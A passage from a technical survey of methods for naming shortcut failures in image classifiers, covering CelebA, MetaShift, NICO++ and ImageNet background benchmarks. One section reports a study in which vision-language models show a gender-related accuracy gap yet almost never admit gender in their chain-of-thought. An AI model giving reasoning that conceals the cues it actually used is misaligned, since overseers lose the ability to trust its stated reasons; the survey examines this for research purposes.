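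Label errors could still matter a lot for this group, because it is much smaller than the groups that differ from it by one label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a split has 7,500 men who are not blond and 2,500 blond women. If 1% of those men have the wrong hair label and 1% of those women have the wrong gender label, 75 men and 25 women would be wrongly included among the "blond men". A group of 180 would then contain 100 people who don't belong in it. The 75 mislabelled men would also make the classifier look worse than it is, because correctly predicting "not blond" for them would count as an error.

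Kim and colleagues offer label errors only as a possible explanation and don't measure them. One person could check all 180 photographs in an afternoon, which would be worth doing before treating "blond men" as a description of what the classifier gets wrong. The hardest cases would be men with light brown or grey hair, since people may reasonably disagree about whether their hair is blond.

### B2T's keywords for blond people

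Kim and colleagues ran B2T on the 19,867 photographs in CelebA's validation set. The ERM classifier got 86.0% of the blond people right and 97.2% of everyone else. These are the 20 keywords for the blond class, with subgroup accuracies in percent:

| Keyword | Score | Accuracy | Keyword | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.22 | 38.2 | outfit | 0.05 | 93.5 |
| player | 0.42 | 27.8 | hair | 0.02 | 91.2 |
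| person | 0.17 | 79.8 | style | 0.00 | 92.2 |
| artist | 0.16 | 69.6 | weight | -0.06 | 93.6 |
| comedy | 0.16 | 88.2 | clothing style | -0.08 | 93.5 |
| film | 0.13 | 88.3 | model | -0.19 | 95.5 |
| actor | 0.08 | 88.2 | premiere | -0.52 | 89.1 |
| face | 0.06 | 88.5 | premiere of comedy | -0.63 | 86.2 |
| love | 0.06 | 91.3 | model and actress | -1.00 | 82.7 |
| clothing | 0.05 | 93.5 | actress | -1.28 | 83.3 |

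The keyword "man" matches the attribute treated as the answer. It has by far the highest score, and accuracy on images with that keyword is 47.8 points below accuracy on the class as a whole. Kim and colleagues tried five captioning models, and all of them produced "man". When they analysed a classifier trained with group DRO, "man" was no longer among its keywords.

The keywords for people who are not blond contain nothing similar. If the classifier treated being a woman as a sign of blond hair, "woman" should be among them, but the highest-scoring keyword is "model", at 0.50, and no keyword has an accuracy below 93.2%. This fits the lopsided correlation, since most women in the data aren't blond and the classifier trained on many of them. The only hint of gender is "actor", whose score of -0.98 means it fits the correctly classified images better.

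Two other keywords for the blond class go with a clear drop in accuracy. Accuracy is 69.6% for "artist", 16.4 points below the class accuracy, and 27.8% for "player", 58.2 points below. Both are unlisted findings, although the drop for "player" is larger than the drop for the listed shortcut.

The score for "player" is only 0.42, and small positive scores aren't very reliable. When Kim and colleagues repeated the scoring with three other vision-language models, the score for "face", a word that should fit every photograph in CelebA, went from slightly negative with CLIP to positive with all three. "Player" scored positive with all four models, though always lower than "man". So the misclassified photographs probably do look more like players, or at least more like whatever these models associate with the word.

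### Three readings of "player"

"Player" may be a stand-in for "man". If the captioning model uses "player" for more men than women, the word will pick out men, and the classifier does badly on blond men anyway. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) show how easily other features can indicate gender. They trained classifiers to guess a person's gender from images with the person blacked out, using four datasets with equal numbers of women and men. These classifiers were right 58% to 66% of the time, and classifiers given only a list of the detected objects were right 71% to 81% of the time. CelebA was not one of the four datasets, and its close-ups of faces leave less room for objects, but a sports shirt or a stadium could still indicate gender.

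However, if "player" were only a stand-in for "man", it should not do worse than "man", and its 27.8% is below the 38.2% for "man". This points to a further failure among men. Sportsmen might have short or wet hair, or wear caps, and the classifier might predict "blond" only when it detects long hair. In that case "player" would be a valid finding, and "man" alone would miss part of the problem.

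The word could also be an artefact of captioning. The captioning model, ClipCap, was trained on Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with their alternative text, whose makers replaced specific names with general terms. A portrait of a footballer could therefore have the caption "player" in the training data even if it showed no ball or pitch. ClipCap may have learned to use the word for certain kinds of photograph, such as blurry ones or ones where the hair is hard to see, and the classifier may fail on those photographs whoever is in them.

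CelebA's gender labels can help to separate these readings. Suppose 36 blond people have "player" in their captions and the classifier gets 10 of them right, which gives the reported 27.8%. All the counts in this table are invented, and each row has the same 10 correct answers out of 36:

| Reading | Men captioned "player" | Other men | Women captioned "player" | Other women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
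| Stand-in for "man" | 8 of 34 (24%) | 36 of 150 (24%) | 2 of 2 | 1,880 of 2,000 (94%) |
| Further failure among men | 8 of 34 (24%) | 66 of 150 (44%) | 2 of 2 | 1,880 of 2,000 (94%) |
| Artefact of captioning | 4 of 10 (40%) | 66 of 150 (44%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 1,880 of 2,000 (94%) |

If "player" only stands in for "man", the classifier does no worse on men whose captions contain the word than on other men. It does clearly worse on them if there is a further failure among men. If the captioning model writes "player" for photographs that are hard for some other reason, the drop should also appear among women. A classifier that fails on athletes of both sexes would produce the same pattern, so someone would still have to look at the photographs and count how many show a player.

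Kim and colleagues don't report this split, though it would take almost no extra work. Captioning the whole validation set took them about 30 minutes on one graphics card, and the gender labels come with the dataset. The small number of blond men is again the harder problem. The smallest count that fits 27.8% is 5 out of 18, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 51%, so the gap between "player" and "man" could easily be chance. Even in the invented row with a further failure among men, a difference of 20 points is only just statistically significant by the usual test.

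A related check would use the classifier trained with group DRO. If that training raised accuracy as much on blond people captioned "player" as on blond men in general, "player" would look like a stand-in for being male. Kim and colleagues compare the two classifiers only on keywords that score above 1.0, and "player" never scores that high.

### Systems that return more than gender

The system in *Say My Name* also turns captions into keywords, but it looks for what the images in a predicted class have in common. During training, it measures how confidently the model gets each misclassified image wrong:

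$$d = \max_c p(c) - p(y),$$

where $p(c)$ is the model's probability for class $c$ and $y$ is the correct class. It stops at the moment when the average of $d$ over the misclassified images is highest, on the theory that a model that is confidently wrong has learned a shortcut.

For the class "blond", the system then takes the images that the model wrongly calls blond and ten representative images that it correctly calls blond. A vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT, describes each one, and any word that appears in at least 15% of the descriptions becomes a candidate. A text encoder turns every description into a list of numbers, and the system computes

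$$E(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{E}_{\text{right}}(c) + \bar{E}_{\text{wrong}}(c)\right), \qquad E^*(c) = E(c) - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} E(i),$$

where the bars are averages over the descriptions and $C$ is the number of classes. Subtracting the average of all classes removes what they share, such as the fact that every CelebA image shows a face. Each candidate's score is its cosine similarity with $E^*(c)$. The system keeps words that score above 0.2 and drops words for the class itself.

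On CelebA, the top word for "blond" is "woman", with a score of 0.49, and the top words for "not blond" are "male" and "man", at about 0.4. This identifies the shortcut more directly than B2T's result, which names its opposite. The results for the two classes aren't independent, though, because with only two classes $E^*(\text{not blond})$ is $E^*(\text{blond})$ with the sign reversed, so any word that scores 0.4 for one class scores -0.4 for the other.

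"Makeup" and "lipstick" also score fairly high for "blond". Ciranni and colleagues take these scores as evidence that the model has learned gender stereotypes. They can't establish that, because a text encoder probably places "makeup" close to "woman" whatever the classifier does. But CelebA labels heavy makeup and lipstick, so the comparison suggested for "player" would work here too, with far more photographs. One could compare how often the classifier wrongly calls women blond when they wear makeup and when they don't.

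Ciranni and colleagues do check that the classifier fails where the keywords suggest it should. Its accuracy is 92.78% on photographs that fit the correlation and 68.06% on those that don't (blond men and women who aren't blond). They don't explain how they combined these last two groups. If they pooled the photographs, blond men would make up less than 2% of this combined group, and the classifier would have to get about 30% of the women wrong. This seems unlikely, since the classifier in the B2T experiment was right for 97.2% of all people without blond hair. An average of the two group accuracies fits better. For example, 95% for the women and 41% for the blond men would give 68%, which would greatly understate how often the classifier fails on blond men.

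*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* reports a result that is harder to reconcile with CelebA's answer key, which lists gender as the shortcut. Its method splits a classifier's internal activations into directions called concepts. It then selects the concepts that a small correction would add to images of a class that the classifier missed and remove from images it wrongly placed in that class. The paper compares the concepts with the listed shortcut using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero when two yes-or-no variables are unrelated. On Waterbirds, the selected concepts have an average correlation of 0.389 with the background, compared with 0.154 for the rest. On CelebA, the selected concepts have an average correlation of 0.163 with gender, compared with 0.124 for the rest, and no concept exceeds 0.4.

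The method nearly fails on CelebA when scored against the reference list. Yet suppressing the selected concepts raised worst-group accuracy by up to 10.4 points, about 19 of the 180 blond men, so those concepts do seem to affect the errors. The classifier may rely on something correlated with gender, such as hair length or makeup. The paper suggests instead that the method struggles to capture an attribute as broad as gender in a single direction. Several directions that each capture part of gender could produce the same results.

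### What vision-language models admit

A vision-language model can also classify the photographs itself and write out its reasoning, so researchers can test directly whether it used the shortcut. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) tested 12 models this way on Waterbirds and CelebA in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They split each dataset into images where the shortcut points to the right answer and images where it points to the wrong one, and call the difference in accuracy between the two groups the accuracy gap.

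GPT-4.1 then sorted each piece of reasoning into one of three categories: the model never mentioned the shortcut, it mentioned the shortcut but would have given the same answer anyway, or it gave its answer at least partly because of the shortcut. Only the last category counts as admitting the shortcut. On Waterbirds, where the shortcut is the environment, the admission rate was 41% to 94%. On CelebA, where the shortcut is gender, it was zero for 11 of the 12 models and 1% for QVQ-72B.

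| Model | CelebA gap | Admits gender | Waterbirds gap | Admits environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 points | 0% | 7 points | 70% |
| o4-mini | 7 points | 0% | 11 points | 87% |
| QVQ-72B | 8 points | 1% | 34 points | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 10 points | 0% | 23 points | 88% |
| Llama-3.2V-11B | 6 points | 0% | 48 points | 41% |
| VLM-R1 | -4 points | 0% | 64 points | 83% |

Balasubramanian and colleagues think that models report using a cue when it is reasonable to use. A lake is some evidence that a bird is a waterbird, whereas a person's gender is a poor reason to call their hair blond. The gaps are also much smaller on CelebA, from -4 to 10 points compared with 7 to 64 on Waterbirds, so there may be less to report. But the size of the gap can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini have similar gaps on the two datasets and still reported using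 the environment most of the time and gender never.

But a gap on CelebA doesn't prove that a model used gender. The experiment has no pairs of photographs that differ only in gender, and blond men may be harder to classify because their hair is shorter or their labels are worse. In that case, a model that judged only the hair would still show a gap, and it would be right not to mention gender. Changing the apparent gender in a photograph without changing the hair would settle this, if an image editor could do it cleanly.

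A description system that relied on a model's own account of its reasoning could therefore score well on Waterbirds and get nothing on CelebA. Asking for a description of the photograph avoids the problem, at least in *Say My Name*, where LLaVA-NeXT, also a vision-language model, used the word "woman" in its captions without being asked to justify an answer.

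## MetaShift and NICO++: photographs sorted by context

MetaShift and NICO++ contain ordinary photographs, as CelebA does, but experimenters decide which class goes with which setting and how strongly, as in Waterbirds. They do this by selecting photographs. For example, to tie cats to indoor scenes, they take many photographs of cats indoors and only a few of cats outdoors. The answer key depends on this selection, so it changes when a paper uses a different selection.

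### How MetaShift gets its contexts

*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) takes its images and labels from a cleaned version of Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with tags for the objects in each picture. The cleaned version has 113,018 images. For each class, MetaShift has one set of photographs per tag, such as "cat with sink" or "cat with fence", and leaves out very small sets. This gives 12,868 sets in 410 classes, with about 200 photographs per set on average. Most tags name other objects in the picture, but 37 describe the general setting, such as "indoor" or "rainy", and 114 describe the object itself, including its colour or an activity such as sitting or jumping.

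One photograph can belong to several sets, and Liang and Zou measure how much two sets share:

$$\text{overlap}(X,Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{\min(|X|,|Y|)}.$$

If 40 photographs show a cat with a sink, 30 show a cat with a faucet and 24 show both, the overlap is 24/30, or 0.8. Selecting photographs by one tag therefore also selects for whatever tends to appear with it. Photographs of dogs outdoors probably show more grass and frisbees than photographs of dogs indoors, but a key that lists only "outdoor" omits both.

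### One dataset, several answer keys

In the best-known version, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. Liang and Zou train on 1,700 photographs in which the exceptions (cats outdoors and dogs indoors) make up 12%, 6% or 1%, and test on 576 photographs split evenly between the four groups. Strengthening the correlation by reducing the exceptions from 12% to 1% lowers the worst-group accuracy of ERM from 71.5% to 56.2%.

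*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pairing with about 17% exceptions, and its validation set has the same mix as its training set. Liang and Zou also have versions with other contexts, two of which are in the table.

| Version | Cats in training | Dogs in training | Evaluation photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Zou, indoor/outdoor | mostly indoors | mostly outdoors | 576, balanced |
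| Konforti and colleagues, indoor/outdoor | 745 indoors, 150 outdoors | 150 indoors, 745 outdoors | 598, same mix as training |
| Liang and Zou, small shift | with a sofa or bed | with a cabinet or bed | 129 dogs with a shelf |
| Liang and Zou, large shift | with a sofa or bed | with a boat or surfboard | 129 dogs with a shelf |

ERM correctly classifies 84.4% of the dogs with a shelf after the small shift and 24.0% after the large one. "Dogs indoors" would be a fair description of the failure after the large shift, but it makes little sense for the small one, where the training photographs of both classes are mostly indoor scenes. B2T would struggle to return "shelf" in either version, because every test photograph has a shelf and the word would fit the correctly and incorrectly classified images equally well.

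Liang and Zou also pair buses with trucks, elephants with horses, and bowls with cups, and they have versions with ten classes. Kim and colleagues use both a two-class and a ten-class version. A score "on MetaShift" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version it refers to.

Liang and Zou call the link between cats and indoor scenes, and between dogs and outdoor scenes, natural. Choi and Lim ran ConceptScope on COCO, the photograph collection from which Visual Genome takes its images. It associated cats with indoor environments, but it also associated dogs with couches and living rooms. The link between dogs and outdoor scenes may therefore come more from how the experimenters selected images than from where people photograph dogs.

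### What an indoor/outdoor key can judge

Suppose B2T returns "street" and "parked" for cats and "room" and "sleeping" for dogs. "Street" and "room" are easy to score as hits, because a street is outdoors and a room is indoors.

"Parked" describes a vehicle, so the captions presumably mention cats near parked cars. An evaluator could accept the word as part of a street scene, just as "boat" could be accepted for a water background. But the cars themselves might cause the errors, perhaps because they hide part of the cat or because the classifier treats vehicles as a sign of a dog. In that case, the classifier would do better on cats in a garden than on cats beside a car, and "outdoors" would be too broad a description of the failure.

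An experiment by Liang and Zou gives some reason to take this seriously. They trained a model on 26 sets of cat and dog photographs, recorded how each training step changed the loss on various sets, and used a regression to estimate which training sets helped or hurt. The indoor cat and indoor dog sets hurt each other, as the indoor/outdoor key would suggest. But training on dogs with trucks conflicted with all the other dog sets, including the outdoor ones. "Outdoors" therefore clearly covers sets that affect a model in different ways, though the experiment doesn't show how a classifier handles cats beside cars.

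"Sleeping" is harder still, because it names an activity. Most photographs of sleeping dogs were probably taken indoors, so the word may just be a stand-in for "indoors". Or the classifier may fail because a curled-up dog hides its legs and muzzle and looks more like a cat. If posture is the problem, the classifier should also do badly on dogs asleep on a lawn, and fairly well on dogs standing in a kitchen. Visual Genome's activity tags could help pick out these photographs, if enough of them have the right tag. The 50 indoor dogs in Konforti and colleagues' validation set would be too few for this test.

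Listed recall does not help here, because "room" already gets full credit for dogs. A score that penalised extra keywords would be worse, since it would count "sleeping" as an error even if "sleeping" were the more accurate description.

### How CB-SLICE finds and names slices

CB-SLICE requires a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a classifier that first predicts whether each concept on a fixed list is present and then predicts the class from those predictions alone. A researcher can therefore change one concept prediction, such as "indoor", and see how this affects the predicted class.

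The system starts with the validation images that the CBM got wrong and looks for the concepts that matter most to its answers. For concept $i$ in one image, it computes

$$T_i = (1-\hat{c}_i)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}_{i=0},\, \hat{y}) + \hat{c}_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}_{i=1},\, \hat{y}),$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, $\hat{y}$ is the original class prediction, and $\hat{y}_{i=0}$ and $\hat{y}_{i=1}$ are the predictions after setting the concept to absent or present. If the model gives "indoor" a probability of 0.8, the effect of setting it to present gets a weight of 0.8 and the effect of setting it to absent gets 0.2. The system averages $T_i$ over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the ten highest concepts per class.

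Next, it clusters the misclassified images by the CBM's confidence in those concepts. Two extra terms in the clustering objective favour slices whose images share both true and predicted concepts. For example, every image in a good slice might show a dog on a rug, with the model wrongly predicting whiskers.

To attach keywords, CB-SLICE changes each concept again, this time measuring how much the change affects which slice an image belongs to. The concepts with the largest average effect become the keywords. Each keyword also comes with the model's prediction (present or absent) and whether that prediction was correct.

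### Two true slices and at least eight others

On MetaShift, Konforti and colleagues treat cats outdoors and dogs indoors as the only true slices. CB-SLICE returns ten slices for a CBM whose two parts were trained together ("joint") and seven for one whose parts were trained one after the other ("sequential"). At least eight of the ten therefore match neither true slice, and these extra slices don't affect the scores.

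The paper evaluates unmatched slices only through examples. In one from Waterbirds, CB-SLICE traces some misclassified landbirds to a wrong prediction of "medium size". About 94% of the images with that label show waterbirds. The CBM correctly classifies roughly 80% of landbirds on water, so the background alone doesn't explain the errors. This may be a real model failure that the scores miss because Waterbirds' reference list has no entry for size.

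The scores are Precision@10 and matched group frequency (MGF), which counts the whole matched slice instead of its top ten images. Both are averages over the two true slices. K-means is plain clustering, and the other four baselines are published systems.

| System | Precision@10, sequential | MGF, sequential | Precision@10, joint | MGF, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
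| GEORGE | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Domino | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| HiBug2 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| K-means | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Spotlight | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

CB-SLICE does best or ties for best, but Konforti and colleagues point out that it has an advantage because it slices only the misclassified images. The accuracies they report for the joint CBM show how much this could help.

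| Group | Validation photographs | Accuracy | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats indoors | 249 | 96.0% | 10 |
| Cats outdoors | 50 | 38.0% | 31 |
| Dogs indoors | 50 | 42.0% | 29 |
| Dogs outdoors | 249 | 94.8% | 13 |

Of the 41 misclassified cats, 31 are outdoors, and of the 42 misclassified dogs, 29 are indoors. Sorting these errors by class alone, into one group of cats and one of dogs, would therefore give an MGF of about 0.72, the same as GEORGE and well above Domino. For the sequential CBM, the same sorting would give about 0.61. CB-SLICE scores higher, at 0.86 and 0.76 respectively, but its lead over sorting by class is much smaller than its lead over K-means.

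Neither score evaluates the keywords. "Indoor" and "outdoor" are on the CBM's concept list, and Domino chooses from sentences built from the same list, so on MetaShift both systems select the answer from a vocabulary that contains it. Selecting a word this way is easier than producing it from a caption, but neither system can produce "sleeping" unless somebody included it in the vocabulary.

The CBM is also much less accurate than an ordinary network on the groups that matter. When trained jointly, it classifies 38.0% of outdoor cats correctly, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary network. Konforti and colleagues reasonably argue that using a dedicated model to debug a dataset is increasingly common. But a slice of the CBM's errors then shows only where the ordinary network may fail, and someone still has to check that it fails on the same images.

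### NICO++ and its thirty pairs

NICO++ contains photographs of classes such as birds and plants in different contexts. Liang and Zou write that the team behind its predecessor, NICO, collected images by entering hand-written phrases into search engines. Yenamandra and colleagues built their benchmark from the six contexts with public labels in NICO++: dim lighting, outdoor, grass, rock, autumn and water.

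They pair each context with one of six classes, such as grass with birds, and select photographs so that 75%, 90% or 95% of those in each context show the paired class. At 95%, nearly all the grass photographs show birds, but that doesn't necessarily mean nearly all the birds are on grass.

Each of the six classes has five contexts that belong to other classes, which gives 30 true slices. The three training sets are small, with 9,349, 8,209 and 7,839 photographs. At 95% correlation, only about 390 photographs show a class in another class's context, so an average slice has around 13 training examples. Yenamandra and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on each set and found that it did worse on these slices, and the gap grew with the correlation.

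### FACTS makes the classifier worse on purpose

On the 95% version, an ordinary network's training accuracy was only 0.1 points higher on photographs that fit the pattern than on those that break it, so its training errors hardly reveal the pattern. FACTS, the system from Yenamandra and colleagues, therefore trains a second network with a heavy penalty on large weights, which pushes it towards a simple rule such as "grass means bird". This network's accuracy gap was 23 points.

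FACTS picks the penalty without knowing the shortcut, by finding the one for which the network's probability for the correct class varies most among images of the same class. A large variation suggests that the network is confident about birds on grass and confidently wrong about birds elsewhere.

FACTS then forms its 36 slices per class from the second network's outputs and CLIP's representation of each image. The outputs separate images that break the pattern from those that fit it, and CLIP helps group similar scenes. In the paper's tests on the 95% version, Precision@10 was 0.58 with the outputs alone, 0.38 with CLIP alone and 0.62 with both. FACTS lists the slices with the lowest accuracy first.

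| System | NICO++ 75% | NICO++ 90% | NICO++ 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure Directions | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Domino | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| FACTS | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Failure Directions scores low because it can return only one slice, and so only one failure, per class. The ten top images of that slice have to serve for five true slices, so the average could not exceed 0.20 even if all ten belonged to true slices. Its score of 0.19 is therefore close to the highest it could get.

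FACTS also misses many of the images it should find. When Yenamandra and colleagues take as many top-ranked images from a predicted slice as the true slice contains, on average only 34% of them belong to the true slice (15% for Domino). The first ten images are much more likely to belong to it than the rest.

### ConceptScope looks only at the training data

ConceptScope starts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites CLIP's representation of an image as a combination of a few "concepts" out of many thousands. Choi and Lim trained the autoencoder on ImageNet without class labels. GPT-4o names each concept from the images that activate it most strongly, but the score does not use these names.

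For each class, the system separates concepts that define the class from those that accompany it. It blanks out the part of the image where a concept appears and uses CLIP to measure how much worse the image then fits the class name. It also runs the reverse test, keeping only that part. Concepts with a high average on the two tests, such as a sea turtle's shell, count as part of the class. Other concepts, such as sand, count as biases if they are more than one standard deviation stronger than average in that class.

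For each class in NICO++, ConceptScope takes the bias concepts of the other classes and retrieves the ten test images of that class that show each concept most strongly. For example, if grass is the bias of the bird class, it looks for plants on grass. Its Precision@10 is 72.9%, 73.1% and 74.0% on the three versions of NICO++, compared with 60.0%, 66.7% and 65.0% for ViG-Bias, the best of the earlier systems in the comparison, and 55.0%, 60.8% and 61.0% for FACTS.

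The scores barely change with the strength of the correlation, which makes sense because the method never trains a classifier on the data. It only has to detect that grass is unusually common among birds, and a correlation of 75% is apparently enough for that. FACTS has to find the exceptions through a network's behaviour, which is harder.

### What thirty entries measure, and what they leave out

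In Yenamandra and colleagues' tests, Domino and FACTS both scored 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.9 on CelebA, but FACTS scored more than twice as high as Domino on NICO++ at 95%. One reason is that the NICO++ score has finer resolution. The CelebA key has a single true slice, so its score depends on ten photographs. Choi and Lim report 100% for FACTS on CelebA instead of 0.9, and a single photograph could account for the difference. NICO++ has 30 slices, so its score depends on 300 photographs, and ConceptScope's 13-point lead over FACTS at 95% is about 39 photographs.

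A longer key also makes lucky answers less useful. "The background" is enough for a hit on Waterbirds, but on NICO++ a system must distinguish birds in water from birds among rocks. The 30 entries are not independent, however, because they all follow from six pairings. A system that finds that birds are paired with grass gets five entries at once.

The key also treats the six contexts as separate, and FACTS assumes that each image has at most one spurious attribute, but contexts can overlap in real photographs. A bird on grass in autumn is also outdoors, but its photograph may have only one of these labels. For some of the 26% of images that ConceptScope gets "wrong" at 95%, it may therefore have identified a context that is present but not labeled. The 26% is about 78 photographs, few enough for someone to check them all and count the real errors.

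Other features have no label. FACTS finds a slice of bird photographs that is given the name "sunset", which is not one of the six contexts, although many of the photographs may be labelled as dim lighting. A bird against a sunset is often a silhouette, with no visible colour or markings. If the classifier fails for that reason, it should also fail on silhouettes against a bright midday sky, and adding more dimly lit birds to the training set might not help much.

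## ImageNet variants: background effects without a full list

ImageNet's training set contains about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, from ants to fire trucks. There is no complete reference list of its shortcuts, because nobody planted them or labelled the context of every photograph. Researchers have instead measured the effect of backgrounds in general, or compiled shortcuts for some classes.

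### ImageNet-9 and its versions

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom et al., 2020) introduced ImageNet-9 to measure how much classifiers depend on backgrounds. The dataset groups 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each broad class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. The dataset leaves out the other 630 ImageNet classes, which include furniture and food.

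They then made versions of the images that differ only in what happens to the object and its background:

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | black rectangle | unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | covered with a repeated strip of background | unchanged |
| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from an image of the same class |
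| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from an image of the next class in a fixed order |

The main measure is the accuracy gap between two of these versions:

$$\text{BG-gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}.$$

Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand both contain pasted objects, so the rough edges from cutting and pasting should affect them about equally. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet got 96.2% on Original, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. If we compared only Original with Mixed-Rand, we would attribute a loss of 19.9 points to the wrong background, but 13.9 of those points are lost even when the new background comes from the right class. The BG-gap, which is the difference between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, is 6.0 points.

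In 2020, the gap was 6 to 14 points for classifiers trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained only on images from the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues tried to explain this difference but left the question open, because training on narrower classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points and adding training data had no noticeable effect.

Classifiers trained on backgrounds alone got 40% to 50% of test images right, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of this accuracy may come from the object, because the size of the removed rectangle is a clue to its class. A classifier trained only on objects against black backgrounds got about 23% of the background-only images right.

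### What the accuracy gap can confirm

A clearly positive gap is evidence that a classifier relies on backgrounds, because its answers change when the class of the background changes. A description system that attributes the classifier's failures to backgrounds is therefore right. But if the reference list contains only "background", then "grass", "sky" and "kitchen" all count as hits for every class.

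The gap doesn't show which background misleads which class. Splitting the Mixed-Rand results by object class and background class leaves only about 50 test images for each of the 81 combinations. Even a reliable result would show only that backgrounds from fish photographs, for example, mislead the classifier about birds, without showing whether the problem is coral, a riverbank or an angler's hands.

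The gap does not detect background shortcuts that only make a classifier confuse members of the same ImageNet-9 class. For example, because ImageNet-9 labels both pelicans and woodpeckers as birds, a pelican pasted onto a forest from another bird photograph belongs to Mixed-Same. If the classifier mistakes the pelican for a woodpecker, its answer still counts as correct, so the gap would not reveal the shortcut in Waterbirds.

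Xiao and colleagues came closer to naming harmful backgrounds by searching for the worst ones. For 87.5% of the objects, they found a background that made the classifier answer with the background's class. The most harmful insect background made it answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects. These backgrounds are individual pictures, so a person could look through them and try to name what they share. The 87.5% comes from a deliberate search for failures, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary backgrounds cause them.

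They also conclude that a standard classifier requires the background for about 35% of images, meaning that it gets the original right and the Mixed-Rand version wrong. Unlike the BG-gap, this comparison doesn't control for the effects of pasting, which probably account for some of the 35%.

### Later measurements

The 2020 gaps are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use the dataset. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports a gap of 2.4 points for iFAM, a network that selects regions of an image and hides the rest before classifying it. More pretraining didn't guarantee a small gap, since networks such as DINOv2 had larger gaps than ordinary ones trained only on ImageNet.

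*LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three ways of training an image encoder on pictures and text. It emphasises the drop from Original, but subtracting one drop from the other gives the BG-gap:

| Training method | Drop to Mixed-Same | Drop to Mixed-Rand | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeVLJEPA | 5.95 | 17.21 | 11.26 |
| InfoNCE | 6.57 | 18.67 | 12.10 |
| SigLIP | 7.03 | 18.09 | 11.06 |

LeVLJEPA has the smallest drops, and SigLIP has the smallest gap. Their gaps differ by only 0.2 points, or about eight of the 4,050 test images, which is too few to rank them. The table mainly shows that encoders from 2026 can still depend heavily on backgrounds.

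*LeVLJEPA*'s choice of measure matters because a drop in accuracy can have several causes. For example, *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes some of CLIP models' errors on altered images to a general lack of robustness instead of a background shortcut.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, replace the choice between a matching and a random background with a scale of 1,000 classes. The last layer of a classifier has a list of weights for each class, and classes that look alike tend to have similar weights. For classes $i$ and $j$ with weights $u_i$ and $u_j$, the distance is

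$$D_{ij} = 1 - \cos(u_i, u_j),$$

which they average over ten classifiers after putting the distances on a common scale. They then paste objects into 1,137 scenes from which they have removed the original object. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant pairs, and the downward trend held for all 35 models they tested.

With the object painted out and only the background left, six representative models still picked the object's exact class from 1,000 options 13.3% of the time. When they were wrong, about a quarter of their answers were among the 25 classes closest to the right one.

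But for a minority of scenes, more often ones related to people than to nature, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the background. "Objects in unfamiliar places" is therefore a fair description of the average failure but is wrong for some scenes. Bersch and colleagues also found that in some of a vision transformer's failures, many separate image patches still pointed to the correct object. The background may have triggered those errors, but part of the problem seems to be how the network combines the patches.

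### Lists made class by class

Researchers have had to go through the classes one at a time to name particular shortcuts. For Salient ImageNet in 2021, Singla and Feizi started from the internal units of a trained network. For each of 232 classes, they took the five units that mattered most to the prediction and found the images that activated each one most strongly. Crowd workers then judged whether the region highlighted in those images was part of the object or something that only appeared with it, such as fingers with a Band-Aid.

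Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, point out that such human judgements are high in quality but hard to scale. A 2022 extension of Salient ImageNet covered all 1,000 classes, but workers were never shown shortcuts that affect only the sixth most important unit.

Spurious ImageNet, which Neuhaus, Augustin, Boreiko and Hein introduced in 2023, adds a test of the classifier. They broke each class's internal features into components, and people inspected the images that best matched each component. When a component looked like a shortcut, they collected photographs that show the shortcut without the object, such as graffiti with no freight car. If a classifier still answers "freight car", it relies on the graffiti. The dataset covers 100 classes. It targets shortcuts that can trigger a class on their own, so it can miss one that changes the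 answer only when the object is hard to see.

Hard ImageNet covers only 15 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including skis and swimming caps. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi chose them in 2022 because annotations in the extended Salient ImageNet suggested especially strong shortcuts. Crowd workers outlined the objects, so an experimenter can delete the skis and check whether the classifier still predicts "ski". The outlines only separate the object from the rest of the image, so the experimenter can't tell from them whether the classifier relied on the snow, the slope or the skier's clothes.

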